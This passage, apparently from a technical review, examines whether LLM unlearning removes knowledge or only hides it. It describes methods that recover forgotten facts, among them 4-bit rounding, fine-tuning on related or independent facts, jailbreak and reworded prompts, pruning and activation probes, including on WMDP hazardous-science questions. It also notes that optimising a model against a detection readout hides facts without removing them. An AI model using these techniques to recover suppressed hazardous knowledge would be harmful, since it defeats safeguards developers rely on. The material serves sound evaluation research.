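| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
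| NPO alone | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, KL term | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

Rounding made the original and never-trained models worse at everything, but it made most of the unlearned models better at both what they were supposed to forget and what they were supposed to keep.

With gradient ascent alone, forget scores stay at zero after rounding, but retain scores are zero too, so the model is ruined. The loss has no lower bound and nothing held the rest of the model in place, so the weights probably moved too far for rounding to undo. NPO alone had ruined its model just as thoroughly by these scores, yet rounding restored some utility, up to 17.8 on Books and 27.9 on News, so small weight changes must have caused part of that collapse.

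At full precision, Zhang and colleagues report, models unlearned using the four methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. At 4 bits, they kept 83%. We can reproduce both figures by adding the verbatim and factual scores on the two collections and dividing by the original model's total at the same precision. The same calculation gives 23% at 8 bits, so rounding to 8 bits makes little difference.

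These averages don't subtract what a model can score without training on the texts. By the same calculation, the never-trained model "keeps" 34% at full precision and 44% at 4 bits. The 21% therefore can't mean that a fifth of the knowledge was left, because a model that never had any of it scores higher. The recovery fraction, computed from the same totals, rises from −0.20 to 0.69. This is a larger rise than in the headline figures, but it ends at a lower point.

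Measured retention also depends on which of the original model's scores is used as the denominator. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report 13% retention on News before rounding and 54% after. Those figures match the verbatim scores alone, divided by the original model's full-precision score of 58.4. But the original model's score drops to 34.2 when it is rounded too. Measured against that score, the rounded unlearned models reproduce the articles 92% as well as the rounded original.

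### Why small changes disappear

Plain rounding handles the weights in blocks. In each block it finds the largest absolute weight, lays out evenly spaced levels and moves every weight to the nearest one. With $N$ bits, the rule is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the step, the distance between neighbouring levels. Zhang and colleagues use an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is then $200/8 = 25$ at 4 bits and $200/128 \approx 1.56$ at 8 bits. Real weights are much smaller, but only the size of a change relative to the step matters.

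At 4 bits, every weight between 12.5 and 37.5 becomes 25. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 30.5, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. If it moves a weight from 37.3 to 37.8, the first value rounds to 25 and the second to 50, so rounding increases the change from 0.5 to 25.

If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket, a shift of size $d$ smaller than the step $\Delta$ moves it across a boundary with probability $d/\Delta$. For a shift of 0.5, that probability is $0.5/25 = 2\%$ at 4 bits and $0.5/1.56 = 32\%$ at 8 bits. So 98% of the weights in the 4-bit model would be the same as without unlearning.

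A change to a weight shows up after rounding only if the weight ends up in a different bucket, as Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler condition that is not quite correct. They first write that the change must exceed a whole step, and then, in their example, that it must exceed 12.5, which is half a step. Neither is a real threshold, because a move from 37.4 to 37.6 crosses into a new bucket, while a move from 13 to 37, almost a full step, stays in the same one.

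Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, because developers want to keep the rest of the model intact. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and MUSE's experiments use a rate of 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Llama 3 8B was trained. A retain term also keeps the model close to its original state.

However, we can't tell how much forgetting should survive just by counting the weights that change buckets. The 2% of weights that cross a boundary jump by 25, fifty times as far as training moved them, so the average movement across all the weights is still 0.5. Rounding replaces a small, coordinated adjustment of every weight with large jumps in a few, and which weights jump depends mostly on how close they already were to a boundary. The effect on the model's behavior has to be tested by experiment.

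Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They plotted how the forget loss and the retain loss change as an unlearned model's weights move in random directions, and found that the forget loss changes much more sharply. On their account, forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the final weights, and the rounding error pushes the model out of it. Both explanations may be partly right. But sharpness doesn't by itself explain why utility rose from 33.7 to 51.3 for gradient ascent with a KL term on Books. The original model scores 50.5 when rounded, so it seems more likely that rounding roughly restored the model that existed before unlearning.

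### Why rounding can't supply the answers

Plain rounding is the cleanest of the recovery tests because its only input is the weights. It follows a fixed rule and uses no passages from the novels, no questions and no training signal, so any information about Harry Potter in the rounded model must already have been in the unlearned weights.

Rounding could conceivably raise any model's scores on these tests, for example by changing how it phrases its answers. The never-trained model is the control for that. On Books, rounding lowered both of its forget scores. On News, its verbatim score fell from 20.8 to 18.5 and its factual score rose from 33.1 to 36.0. A general effect of about three points would explain little of the increase for gradient ascent with a KL term, whose factual score on News rose from 27.1 to 50.9.

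The result also gives "stored knowledge" an unusually literal meaning. Someone who has only the unlearned weights, and no knowledge of the forget set, can round those weights to four bits and get a model that recites much of the set. The low score at full precision accurately reflected what that version of the model would say, but the developer would have been wrong to conclude that the text was gone from the weights.

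GPTQ and AWQ, two common rounding methods, choose how to round by running the model on a small sample of calibration text, often from a general source such as Wikipedia. In principle, this text could add information to the model. On News, a model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL term scored 49.3 for factual memory with GPTQ and 49.8 with AWQ, against 50.9 with plain rounding. The calibration text evidently added no information, and the more careful rounding didn't preserve the forgetting either.

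The effect also appears with RMU, a method outside the six that pushes internal activations towards a random vector. RMU left the Books model with a score of zero for both factual memory and utility. After rounding to 4 bits, the same model scored 29.3 and 41.8. Zhang and colleagues also tested RWKU, a benchmark of facts about 200 famous people that the model had learned in ordinary pretraining. Rounding raised scores on direct questions from 27.6 to 49.3 after gradient ascent, from 25.7 to 47.3 after training the model to say it didn't know, and from 36.1 to only 42.7 after NPO. The original model scored 76.4 at full precision, but we can't turn these rises into recovery fractions without a rounded original and a never-trained model for comparison.

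### The recovery fraction for the Harry Potter novels

For Books and News we can, because MUSE has both comparison models and Zhang and colleagues rounded them too. The fraction places the unlearned model between the never-trained model at 0 and the original at 1. For gradient ascent with a KL term on Books, verbatim memory at 4 bits gives

$$\frac{75.6 - 13.6}{85.3 - 13.6} = 0.86$$

and factual memory gives

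$$\frac{34.6 - 24.1}{36.8 - 24.1} = 0.83$$

The fractions for verbatim and factual memory agree well, but the verbatim one is more reliable. After rounding, the original and never-trained models are 71.7 points apart on verbatim memory but only 12.7 apart on factual memory, so a two-point error in the unlearned model's factual score would move that fraction by 0.16. The table gives the 4-bit fractions for all four methods with a retain term.

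| Method | Books, verbatim | Books, factual | News, verbatim | News, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| NPO, KL term | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

After unlearning by gradient ascent with retain training, the Books model rounded to four bits reproduces hardly more of the novels than a model never trained on them, but it answers questions about them nearly as well as the rounded original. A tester who checked only for copied passages would have passed this model even though it could still answer those questions.

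At full precision, the same calculation for gradient ascent with a KL term gives −0.02 for verbatim memory, which looks like nearly perfect unlearning. For factual memory it gives

$$\frac{15.1 - 28.9}{59.4 - 28.9} = -0.45$$

so the model answers questions about the novels much worse than one that never saw them. The likeliest cause is general damage, because the model's utility had fallen from 66.9 to 33.7, while the never-trained model scored 74.5. The two collections in Books also cover the same fictional world, so a method that suppresses answers about Hogwarts will suppress some that the model could have learned from the encyclopedia.

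The exact size of this fraction is uncertain. In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues list a full-precision factual score of 25.1 for what appears to be the same method, with identical results at 4 bits. That score would make the fraction −0.12, which is still negative.

The 15.1 score partly reflects damage to the model, and rounding the weights both repaired that damage and restored the facts. A developer who assumes lower scores are better would count 15.1 as a success.

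### Larger changes and what they cost

If forgetting disappears because the weight changes are too small, the obvious remedy is to make them larger, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold. To limit the harm, they updated only the modules where the forget loss had the largest gradients, which on Books were between 1% and 10% of the network's modules. They call this method SURE.

On Books, SURE cut the 4-bit verbatim score of gradient ascent with a KL term from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the never-trained model's 13.6. The factual score fell from 34.6 to 28.4, and utility from 51.3 to 35.5. With NPO and a KL term, SURE again stopped most of the copying, but the factual score was 36.9, slightly above the original model's 36.8 after rounding. Gradient ascent with retain training kept its forget scores low after rounding, at 0.0 and 4.8, and kept most of its utility on the retain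 set, which it was trained on. But at full precision, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on a set of trivia questions fell from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Later methods try to make lasting changes more efficiently. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a loss that enforces a minimum gap between the unlearned and original models' outputs, to push weights over the rounding boundaries. During training, Wang and colleagues simulate rounding error in the weights that most affect the forget loss, and they update only selected layers. On News at 4 bits, their version of gradient ascent with a KL term scores 33.0 for factual memory and 38.9 for utility, compared with 34.6 and 32.5 for SURE. The improvement is modest, and the rounded never-trained model has a utility of 46.5. *Fast Unlearning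 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that factual memory on News rises by 9.4 points after rounding, but only to 28.8, which is still below the never-trained model's score.

Abitante and colleagues leave the original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and train an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is the small dimension they share and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Because the addition has few free parameters, they could use learning rates 10 to 70 times those of MUSE without ruining the model. They then merged the addition into the weights and rounded the result. For NPO with retain training on Books, utility at 4 bits was 58.1, compared with 50.2 for ordinary unlearning. For gradient ascent with a KL term, also on Books, they describe both forget scores as near zero. On factual questions, that is again well below the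 never-trained model's score.

The strongest results come from *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method changes one matrix in each of a few layers that seem important for recalling facts. It pushes the activations for forget texts away from their original values, and filters out the parts of each update that would disturb the activations for retain texts. On Books, factual memory was 26.7 at full precision and 16.7 at 4 bits, and verbatim memory stayed below 2, but utility fell from 62.0 to 48.0. On News, factual memory was 0.3 at full precision and 0.4 at 4 bits, and utility fell only from 53.1 to 49.1. The method also worked after rounding on the WMDP questions about hazardous science, where Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on biology before rounding and 29.3% after.

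The News score of 0.3 is oddly low, though, because a model that never read the forgotten articles scores 33.3 on the same questions. This gives a recovery fraction of −1.10. General damage can't explain the low score, since the model answers questions about the retained articles almost as well as the never-trained model does. Differences in topic or style can't explain it either, because MUSE divided the articles at random. Either the model still recognises the forgotten articles and fails on them for that reason, or it now fails on any news story it hasn't read. Testing it on articles outside both sets could distinguish these explanations. If the model does recognise the forgotten articles, its weights still hold some trace of them, though not necessarily the answers.

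### Why a model can pass without having lost the facts

Rounding weights to four bits erases changes that are small relative to the gap between adjacent 4-bit values. If unlearning worked by making many small changes, as it did with most of the methods in MUSE, rounding undoes them and the facts return. Larger changes survive rounding, so the 4-bit score will be low whether they removed a fact or only blocked it.

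The method of Abitante and colleagues adds a second matrix to the original, which still encodes everything it did before. Anyone who knew the addition could subtract it and recover the original model. Without it, recovery is harder, and some of the facts may be out of reach. But we can't tell from a low score after rounding whether they are, because the developers chose the size of the addition so that rounding would not remove it. Wang and colleagues go further and simulate the test during training.

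Recovering the novels at 4 bits therefore shows that they were in the weights, but failing to recover them shows only that the unlearning changes were large enough to survive the rounding or that the model is too damaged to answer. Fang and colleagues also tested KUDA for traces of the training data and with prompts that stress the key words in each question. None of their three robustness tests involved retraining the model, and retraining on ten harmless biology passages was enough to restore an RMU model almost completely.

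## Reading removed answers from a model's internal activations

A low score, before or after rounding, shows only that the model did not give the answers. Anyone with the weights can also test whether the model's activations still contain the missing facts.

### How a probe works

Take the question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" with two options, A for Oasis and B for Blur. The model reads the prompt, and the tester saves one layer's activations at the last token as a vector $h$. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, $h$ has 4,096 entries. The tester does the same for several hundred other questions, placing the right answer at A or B by chance, and trains a small classifier called a probe to predict the correct letter from $h$. Most probes are linear:

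$$P(\text{A is correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the model.

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any set of answers to 600 questions, even random ones, so its accuracy on its training questions doesn't show that the model still holds the answers. The tester instead scores the probe on facts left out of its training. If the Boardwalk question is one of these, the probe can't have learned from training that Oasis is the right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this design for WMDP in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. They train a four-way linear probe on half the questions, test it on the other half, and expect 25% accuracy if unlearning has worked. Their probe reads the scores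 the model gives to its output tokens, so it can miss information that is present in the middle layers but doesn't reach the output.

A different technique reads intermediate layers through the model's own vocabulary. To choose a word, a model multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The "logit lens" applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, and the tester looks at how high "Oasis" ranks. This can fail if earlier layers encode the same information differently from the last one. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, therefore use a "Jacobian lens", which first translates the activations:

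$$z = W_U \,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect a later layer, averaged over generic text. Norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output.

Neither lens is given the correct answers, so neither can have learned that Oasis is right. But a lens only picks up facts in a form close to the words the model would say, while a probe can use any linear pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones. The probe in the example needs both bands in the prompt, so it tests only whether the model recognizes the right one.

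### An early test on Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, trained a Llama 2 chat model to forget the novels by fine-tuning it on versions of the text in which generic terms replaced the distinctive ones. The only leaks they found were of the kind of knowledge available on Wikipedia, and they released the model so that others could look for more.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) responded to the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In the original measure of success, "Familiarity", GPT-4 grades how much Harry Potter material a model adds when it continues a passage. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model.

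| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity still below the original's |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Modest rise in Familiarity |
| Opening lines or a summary of the story in the prompt | Rise in Familiarity |
| Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books | Close to the original's starting level after 8,000 |
| 1,239 trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse with two options |
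| Probes on each layer | As accurate as on the original for easy questions, slightly less for hard ones |
| Original model told to feign ignorance | Unlearned model still had the lower Familiarity |
| Five related subjects | Familiarity fell in four, including English mythology |

Tests using jailbreaks, story context, fine-tuning, trivia and probes all suggested that knowledge remained. The translated prompts did not, though the original model also did badly in those languages. The last two tests instead examined whether unlearning worked better than a simple instruction and what else it had damaged.

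The fine-tuning result is the weakest of the five, because 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series and could have taught any model the names that raise its Familiarity score. The trivia result is much stronger evidence. To score well on Familiarity, a model must write words such as "Hogwarts", which Eldan and Russinovich had trained it not to do. Most of the gap disappeared on the trivia questions, which a model can answer with A or B without writing those words.

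Lynch and colleagues ran the probes on last-token activations from the same two-option questions. On easy questions, probes on either model were more accurate than the original model's own answers. The researchers also tried a method that finds a direction in the activations and uses the correct answers only to decide which end means "true". It did about equally well on both models for easy questions, but its accuracy varied a lot between layers. On hard questions, it barely matched the models' own answers.

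This was an early result on one small model and one unlearning method. It had no never-trained model for comparison, which matters especially for the probes.

### What a probe can learn for itself

GPT-4 helped write the trivia questions, and the wrong options in the easy set were less plausible and less closely tied to Harry Potter. A probe could do well on that set by learning to pick whichever option sounds more like Harry Potter, which would also work on questions outside its training data. This shortcut might also explain why the probes outperformed the model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues took that gap as a sign of knowledge the model does not output.

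One way to check what a probe has learned for itself, rather than read from the model's activations, is to retrain it on control labels. These are answers assigned by coin flip in place of the correct ones. Suppose two wordings of the Boardwalk question share a random label, and one is in the training set while the other is held out. A probe that scores well above 50% on the held-out wordings must have memorised labels during training, because the model's activations contain no information about the coin flips. Control labels reveal this leak, but they can't detect a probe that picks the more plausible option, because randomising the answers also removes their link with plausibility.

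The tester also trains a fresh probe on the never-trained model's activations for the same questions. This probe's accuracy shows how well a probe can do from general knowledge and hints in the wording alone. The tester can then compute a recovery fraction from the three probe accuracies, the same way as from benchmark scores.

The same control matters for activation patching, in which a tester copies activations from one run into another to see whether an answer returns. If the receiving model already stores the fact, its later layers may supply the answer. *TULIP* (2026) reports an experiment with receiving models that had never learned the facts. When the copied activations came from late enough in the network, these models produced the answers just as well as a model that had learned the facts. The late layers' ability to produce an answer from copied activations is therefore not evidence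 that they store it.

### Forgetting that relearning can and cannot reverse

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how far unlearning had moved the activations as a whole, rather than looking for particular answers in them. They tested whether this measure separated models that could recover from models that could not.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The researchers compared the main direction before and after unlearning, and measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane of the top two directions. Averaging that movement over all layers gives the mean PCA distance. They also used centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similar the overall arrangement of activations is before and after unlearning, and Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight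 affects the output probabilities.

In the main experiment, Yi-6B unlearned arXiv abstracts and computer code in a series of requests and then relearned the same texts. The table gives results for gradient ascent after 100 requests. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy, unlearned | Accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
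|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

After unlearning, each of the three models could be judged either a success or badly damaged, and accuracy gave little indication of which would recover. PCA distance was more informative, as it was more than ten times as large for the model that didn't recover as for the other two. In the two that recovered, the arrangement of activations also largely survived.

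In a similar run at a learning rate of 0.000006, accuracy fell to zero. It stayed at 0.03% or below after four-bit rounding, reworded prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples from the forget set. Relearning the forget set then raised it to about 78%, a recovery the first four tests had missed.

It is harder to say how much of the recovery was recall, because the relearning text contained everything the model was supposed to remember. Training on an equal amount of unrelated text still raised accuracy from zero to 65.7%, and that text could not have taught the model the forget set. But unlearning on this scale had also badly damaged the models' general abilities. At a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, about the level of guessing, and relearning brought it back to 70.2%. Xu and colleagues did not test a model never trained on the forget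 set, so some of the 65.7% may reflect repaired language ability and general knowledge.

Calling unlearning "irreversible" can also mislead. The model unlearned at the highest rate could not learn the forget set even when given it again, although a never-trained model could. Its failure to relearn therefore looks like damage to the model and is weak evidence that the knowledge was deleted.

A given PCA distance also doesn't mean the same thing for every method. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model unlearned by gradient ascent moved by 2.56 and recovered from zero to 77.2%. A model unlearned by NPO moved by only 1.26, yet it recovered from 20.6% to just 43.6%. The distance may help a developer tuning one method on one model, but there is no general threshold.

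The most promising result came from combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set and updating only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy on Yi-6B fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after relearning on unrelated text. Xu and colleagues describe this forgetting as seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic, though retain-set accuracy also dropped by 14 points.

### Whether activations forecast recovery

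Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, returned to probes, but theirs predict whether a text belongs to the forget set. They train one probe on the original model's final hidden layer and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. If $Y$ records membership and $B$ and $U$ are the two models' activations, the information they share is

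$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\big]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about membership before looking at the activations, and the terms in brackets are the two probes' prediction losses. With equal numbers of forget and retain texts, $I_\cap$ can reach one bit. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, it was between 0.07 and 0.45 bits after unlearning on TOFU. For models retrained without the forget set, it was at most 0.003.

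So the unlearned models still treat forgotten authors differently, but that doesn't mean they hold the answers. Unlearning trains a model to handle those authors in a special way, which could leave a trace that a model never trained on them lacks. The score was still useful as a warning, because it correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with how well brief fine-tuning brought knowledge back, and at 0.45 to 0.56 with how well removing a direction from the activations did.

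Song and colleagues looked for the answers more directly, in 398 published models unlearned on TOFU by eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept only the questions where the model did not output the name. They counted an author as accessible if any piece of the name appeared in the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens at any layer and position they checked. They then put each model's share of accessible authors on the same scale as the recovery fraction.

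The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the never-trained one (73% significantly so). The signal was absent for comparable authors that the models had never seen. The accessibility scores also agreed fairly well with an independent measure of depth of removal from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), with a correlation of −0.72.

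Next, Song and colleagues retrained a selection of these models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the never-trained model the same retraining and subtracted its gains. Models with higher accessibility recovered more facts (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (correlation −0.70). When they looked for words from the answers as well as names, and compared only models unlearned by the same method, the correlation with recovery rose to 0.71. It was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the ones whose recovery a developer would most want to predict.

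The forecast failed for single facts. Given one fact that returned and one that did not, the planned version of the measure ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The probability the model assigned to the answer before retraining did slightly better, at 58.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so retraining on a few authors reopens it for the rest. Noise may also contribute, since a single fact's score isn't averaged over many questions as a model's score is.

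They also tried training models to lower the accessibility score. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%, and the depth measure barely changed. The training had evidently made the names harder to detect with the lens without removing the facts, so a developer who optimises a readout can no longer trust it as a check.

### When a probe finds nothing

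RMU shows most clearly that a failed probe does not prove removal, because its developers' probes found almost nothing in a model that later recovered most of its score. The logit lens, which reads activations as predictions over the vocabulary, fails in the same way. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports 28.6% accuracy for the RMU model, both from its ordinary answers and from the logit lens. Removing a direction from the activations raised the model's accuracy to 39.8%, and pruning weights raised it to 40.6%, compared with 44.3% for the original model. Pruning adds no cybersecurity facts, so the unlearned weights must have held much of what the lens missed.

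Rewording questions can also bypass the block. When Łucki and colleagues reworded biology questions, the RMU model scored only 2.2 points below the original model at one setting.

The likely reason is that a probe can only read what the model has computed for a particular prompt. RMU corrupts the input to the later layers, so the model may not compute the answer even if the weights that connect the club to the band are untouched. A probe can also fail because the tester picked the wrong layer, had too few training questions, or used a linear classifier on information that isn't encoded linearly.

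The two 2026 audits show that a low reading can be hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues found less shared information in RMU models than in any others they unlearned, while Song and colleagues gave RMU a median accessibility of 0.88, among the highest. The audits measure different things at different layers, and results also depend heavily on settings. In the second study, one group of RMU models scored 0.05 and recovered nothing after retraining, while another scored 0.59 and recovered 69.5% of the facts. Because Goel and colleagues' estimator gives only a lower bound on the information present, a score near zero cannot certify unlearning, although they suggest it could. A high score is still a reason to fail a model.

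When a benchmark score is low, developers can learn more from a successful probe than from a failed one. If the probe scores higher on held-out facts than it does with control labels and with a never-trained model, the activations still carry information about the answers on those prompts, and the benchmark score understates what the model retains. If the probe fails, the developer learns only that one probe found nothing in one set of activations. The weights also determine what the model computes on other prompts and after further training, which neither a benchmark nor a probe fully covers.

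## Retraining on some facts to recover other, independent facts

Retraining can bring out facts that a probe misses, but the training text may teach the model the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) address this problem by retraining the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then asking it about others.

### Why the facts must be independent

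Deeb and Roger split the facts that a developer wants to remove into two sets, T for training and V for validation, and make a model unlearn both. They then train that model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose T includes the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, 1975, and V includes the year Pac-Man came out, 1980. Nobody could work out the second date from the first. If retraining the model on facts like the first makes it correctly answer questions about facts like the second far more often than it would by guessing, the answers must already have been in its weights.

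If unlearning had deleted each fact, training on T would not recover the facts in V. But if unlearning left the facts in place and added a general tendency not to give them, training on T would weaken that tendency, and the facts in V would return too. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes something similar in very small models. After the experimenters erased one logical clause, training on unrelated clauses consistently moved the weights back along the path of the erasure, which random drift would not do.

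Independence also let Deeb and Roger retrain on hundreds of facts, whereas testers who worry about giving away answers have to stop after a few samples. Deeb and Roger also didn't have to judge whether a model had relearned suspiciously fast, for which they saw no reliable baseline.

### Removal as zero mutual information

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In a hypothetical second world, it was founded in 1949 and every document gives that year. A developer trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning procedure to both. Someone then receives one of the two sets of weights and has to say which world it came from. If unlearning has fully removed the year, they can do no better than chance. The weights may still differ because training is partly random, but not in any way that depends on the year.

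Deeb and Roger write this condition as

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ is the weights after the original training, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the correct answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the unlearned weights reduce uncertainty about the answer. With two equally likely years, that uncertainty starts at one bit. If someone could identify the right world 90% of the time, at most 0.47 bits of it would remain, so the weights would hold at least 0.53 bits about the founding year.

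The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to prevent that inference.

The definition is also much stricter than a low benchmark score. A model trained to avoid the true year fails it, because the year the model avoids depends on which year is true. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the study, Roger discusses a reader's related objection that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap whose shape would let the model recover the rest from a little new text. A retraining test would then fail a model that had really lost the facts. Roger doubts that the test would be too strict in that case, because a malicious user or the model itself might also be able to use the gap. For example,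 if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could swap the answers back.

Nobody can train large models in thousands of alternative worlds, so Deeb and Roger replace the definition with a contest between a developer and an attacker:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

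The developer looks for the unlearning procedure that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the best possible attack by someone who has the weights and the facts in T. Retraining on T is only one such attack, and a better one might raise accuracy on V when retraining does not.

### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mostly with Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Example | Where the model learned it | How they kept T and V apart |
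|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Pac-Man came out in 1980 | Pretraining | Random split of 20th-century events |
| MMLU | The moving coil of a dynamometer wattmeter needs a high resistance | Pretraining | Different groups of school and university subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts the system calls a process can make | Pretraining | Random split after removing overlapping questions |
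| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning | Randomly generated names and years |

Deeb and Roger had to build WMDP-Deduped because the original hazard benchmark contains near-duplicates, such as two almost identical questions about one file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and batches of questions that test a skill using a single template. They removed the templated questions by searching for keywords and the near-duplicates by measuring similarity in meaning, then checked by hand some of the most similar pairs that remained. They left out chemistry and kept 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the questions they rejected were not really duplicates.

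In each dataset, T had 628 facts and V had 157. For unlearning, Deeb and Roger used plain statements of the facts, which GPT-4o had written from the questions. They used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method would get no credit for suppressing only one wording. They tried RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on statements of the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on questions the model should still answer dropped by no more than 5%.

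They tried six learning rates for the retraining, ran six passes through T and kept the best accuracy on V. This is reasonable for an attack, though choosing the best of many noisy scores slightly raises the result even for a model that only guesses. They averaged over two choices of V, with a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88% with all three methods.

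This doesn't mean that 88% of the facts survived, because the recovery rate doesn't subtract what a model can get by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% after retraining. A rate of 88% then corresponds to an accuracy of 52.8%. With guessing at 25%, the share of the original model's advantage that returned is

$$\frac{52.8 - 25}{60 - 25} = 79\%$$

In this example, a model that had lost every fact and only guessed would still have a recovery rate of $25/60 = 42\%$. The correction gets larger if a model never trained on the facts can rule out some options. If it scored 40%, as might happen on MMLU, the recovery fraction would be only 0.64. Even so, far more came back than should have if any of these methods had removed the facts.

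Stronger unlearning didn't prevent retraining from recovering the facts. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on Years until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but accuracy on V was still high after retraining. The facts sometimes also returned when unlearning was done without the retain term. So the need to protect other abilities can't be the main reason that unlearning failed to remove these facts. Deeb and Roger also retrained the Zephyr-7B model that RMU's developers had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Deduped.

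### Facts learned in fine-tuning

For the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger could also approximate a never-trained model by using Llama before it had learned any of the birthdays. When they retrained it on T, its accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%.

We can use that figure to see how little came back. In a related experiment, a model trained on the birthdays reached 98%. If the original model here also scored about 98% after retraining, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of 34.3%, and the recovery fraction would be

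$$\frac{34.3 - 31.2}{98 - 31.2} = 0.05$$

On this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers look close to complete removal.

An earlier version of the study reported that retraining did recover the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found a few names listed with more than one birthday. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, the result for these two methods reversed. Roger suggested that benchmarks built on facts added by fine-tuning, such as TOFU, might overestimate how well unlearning works, but stressed that they had seen this in only one dataset.

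Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so it may undo a small, recent change quite well. It has no comparable way to return a model to its state before it learned about Pac-Man from thousands of web pages.

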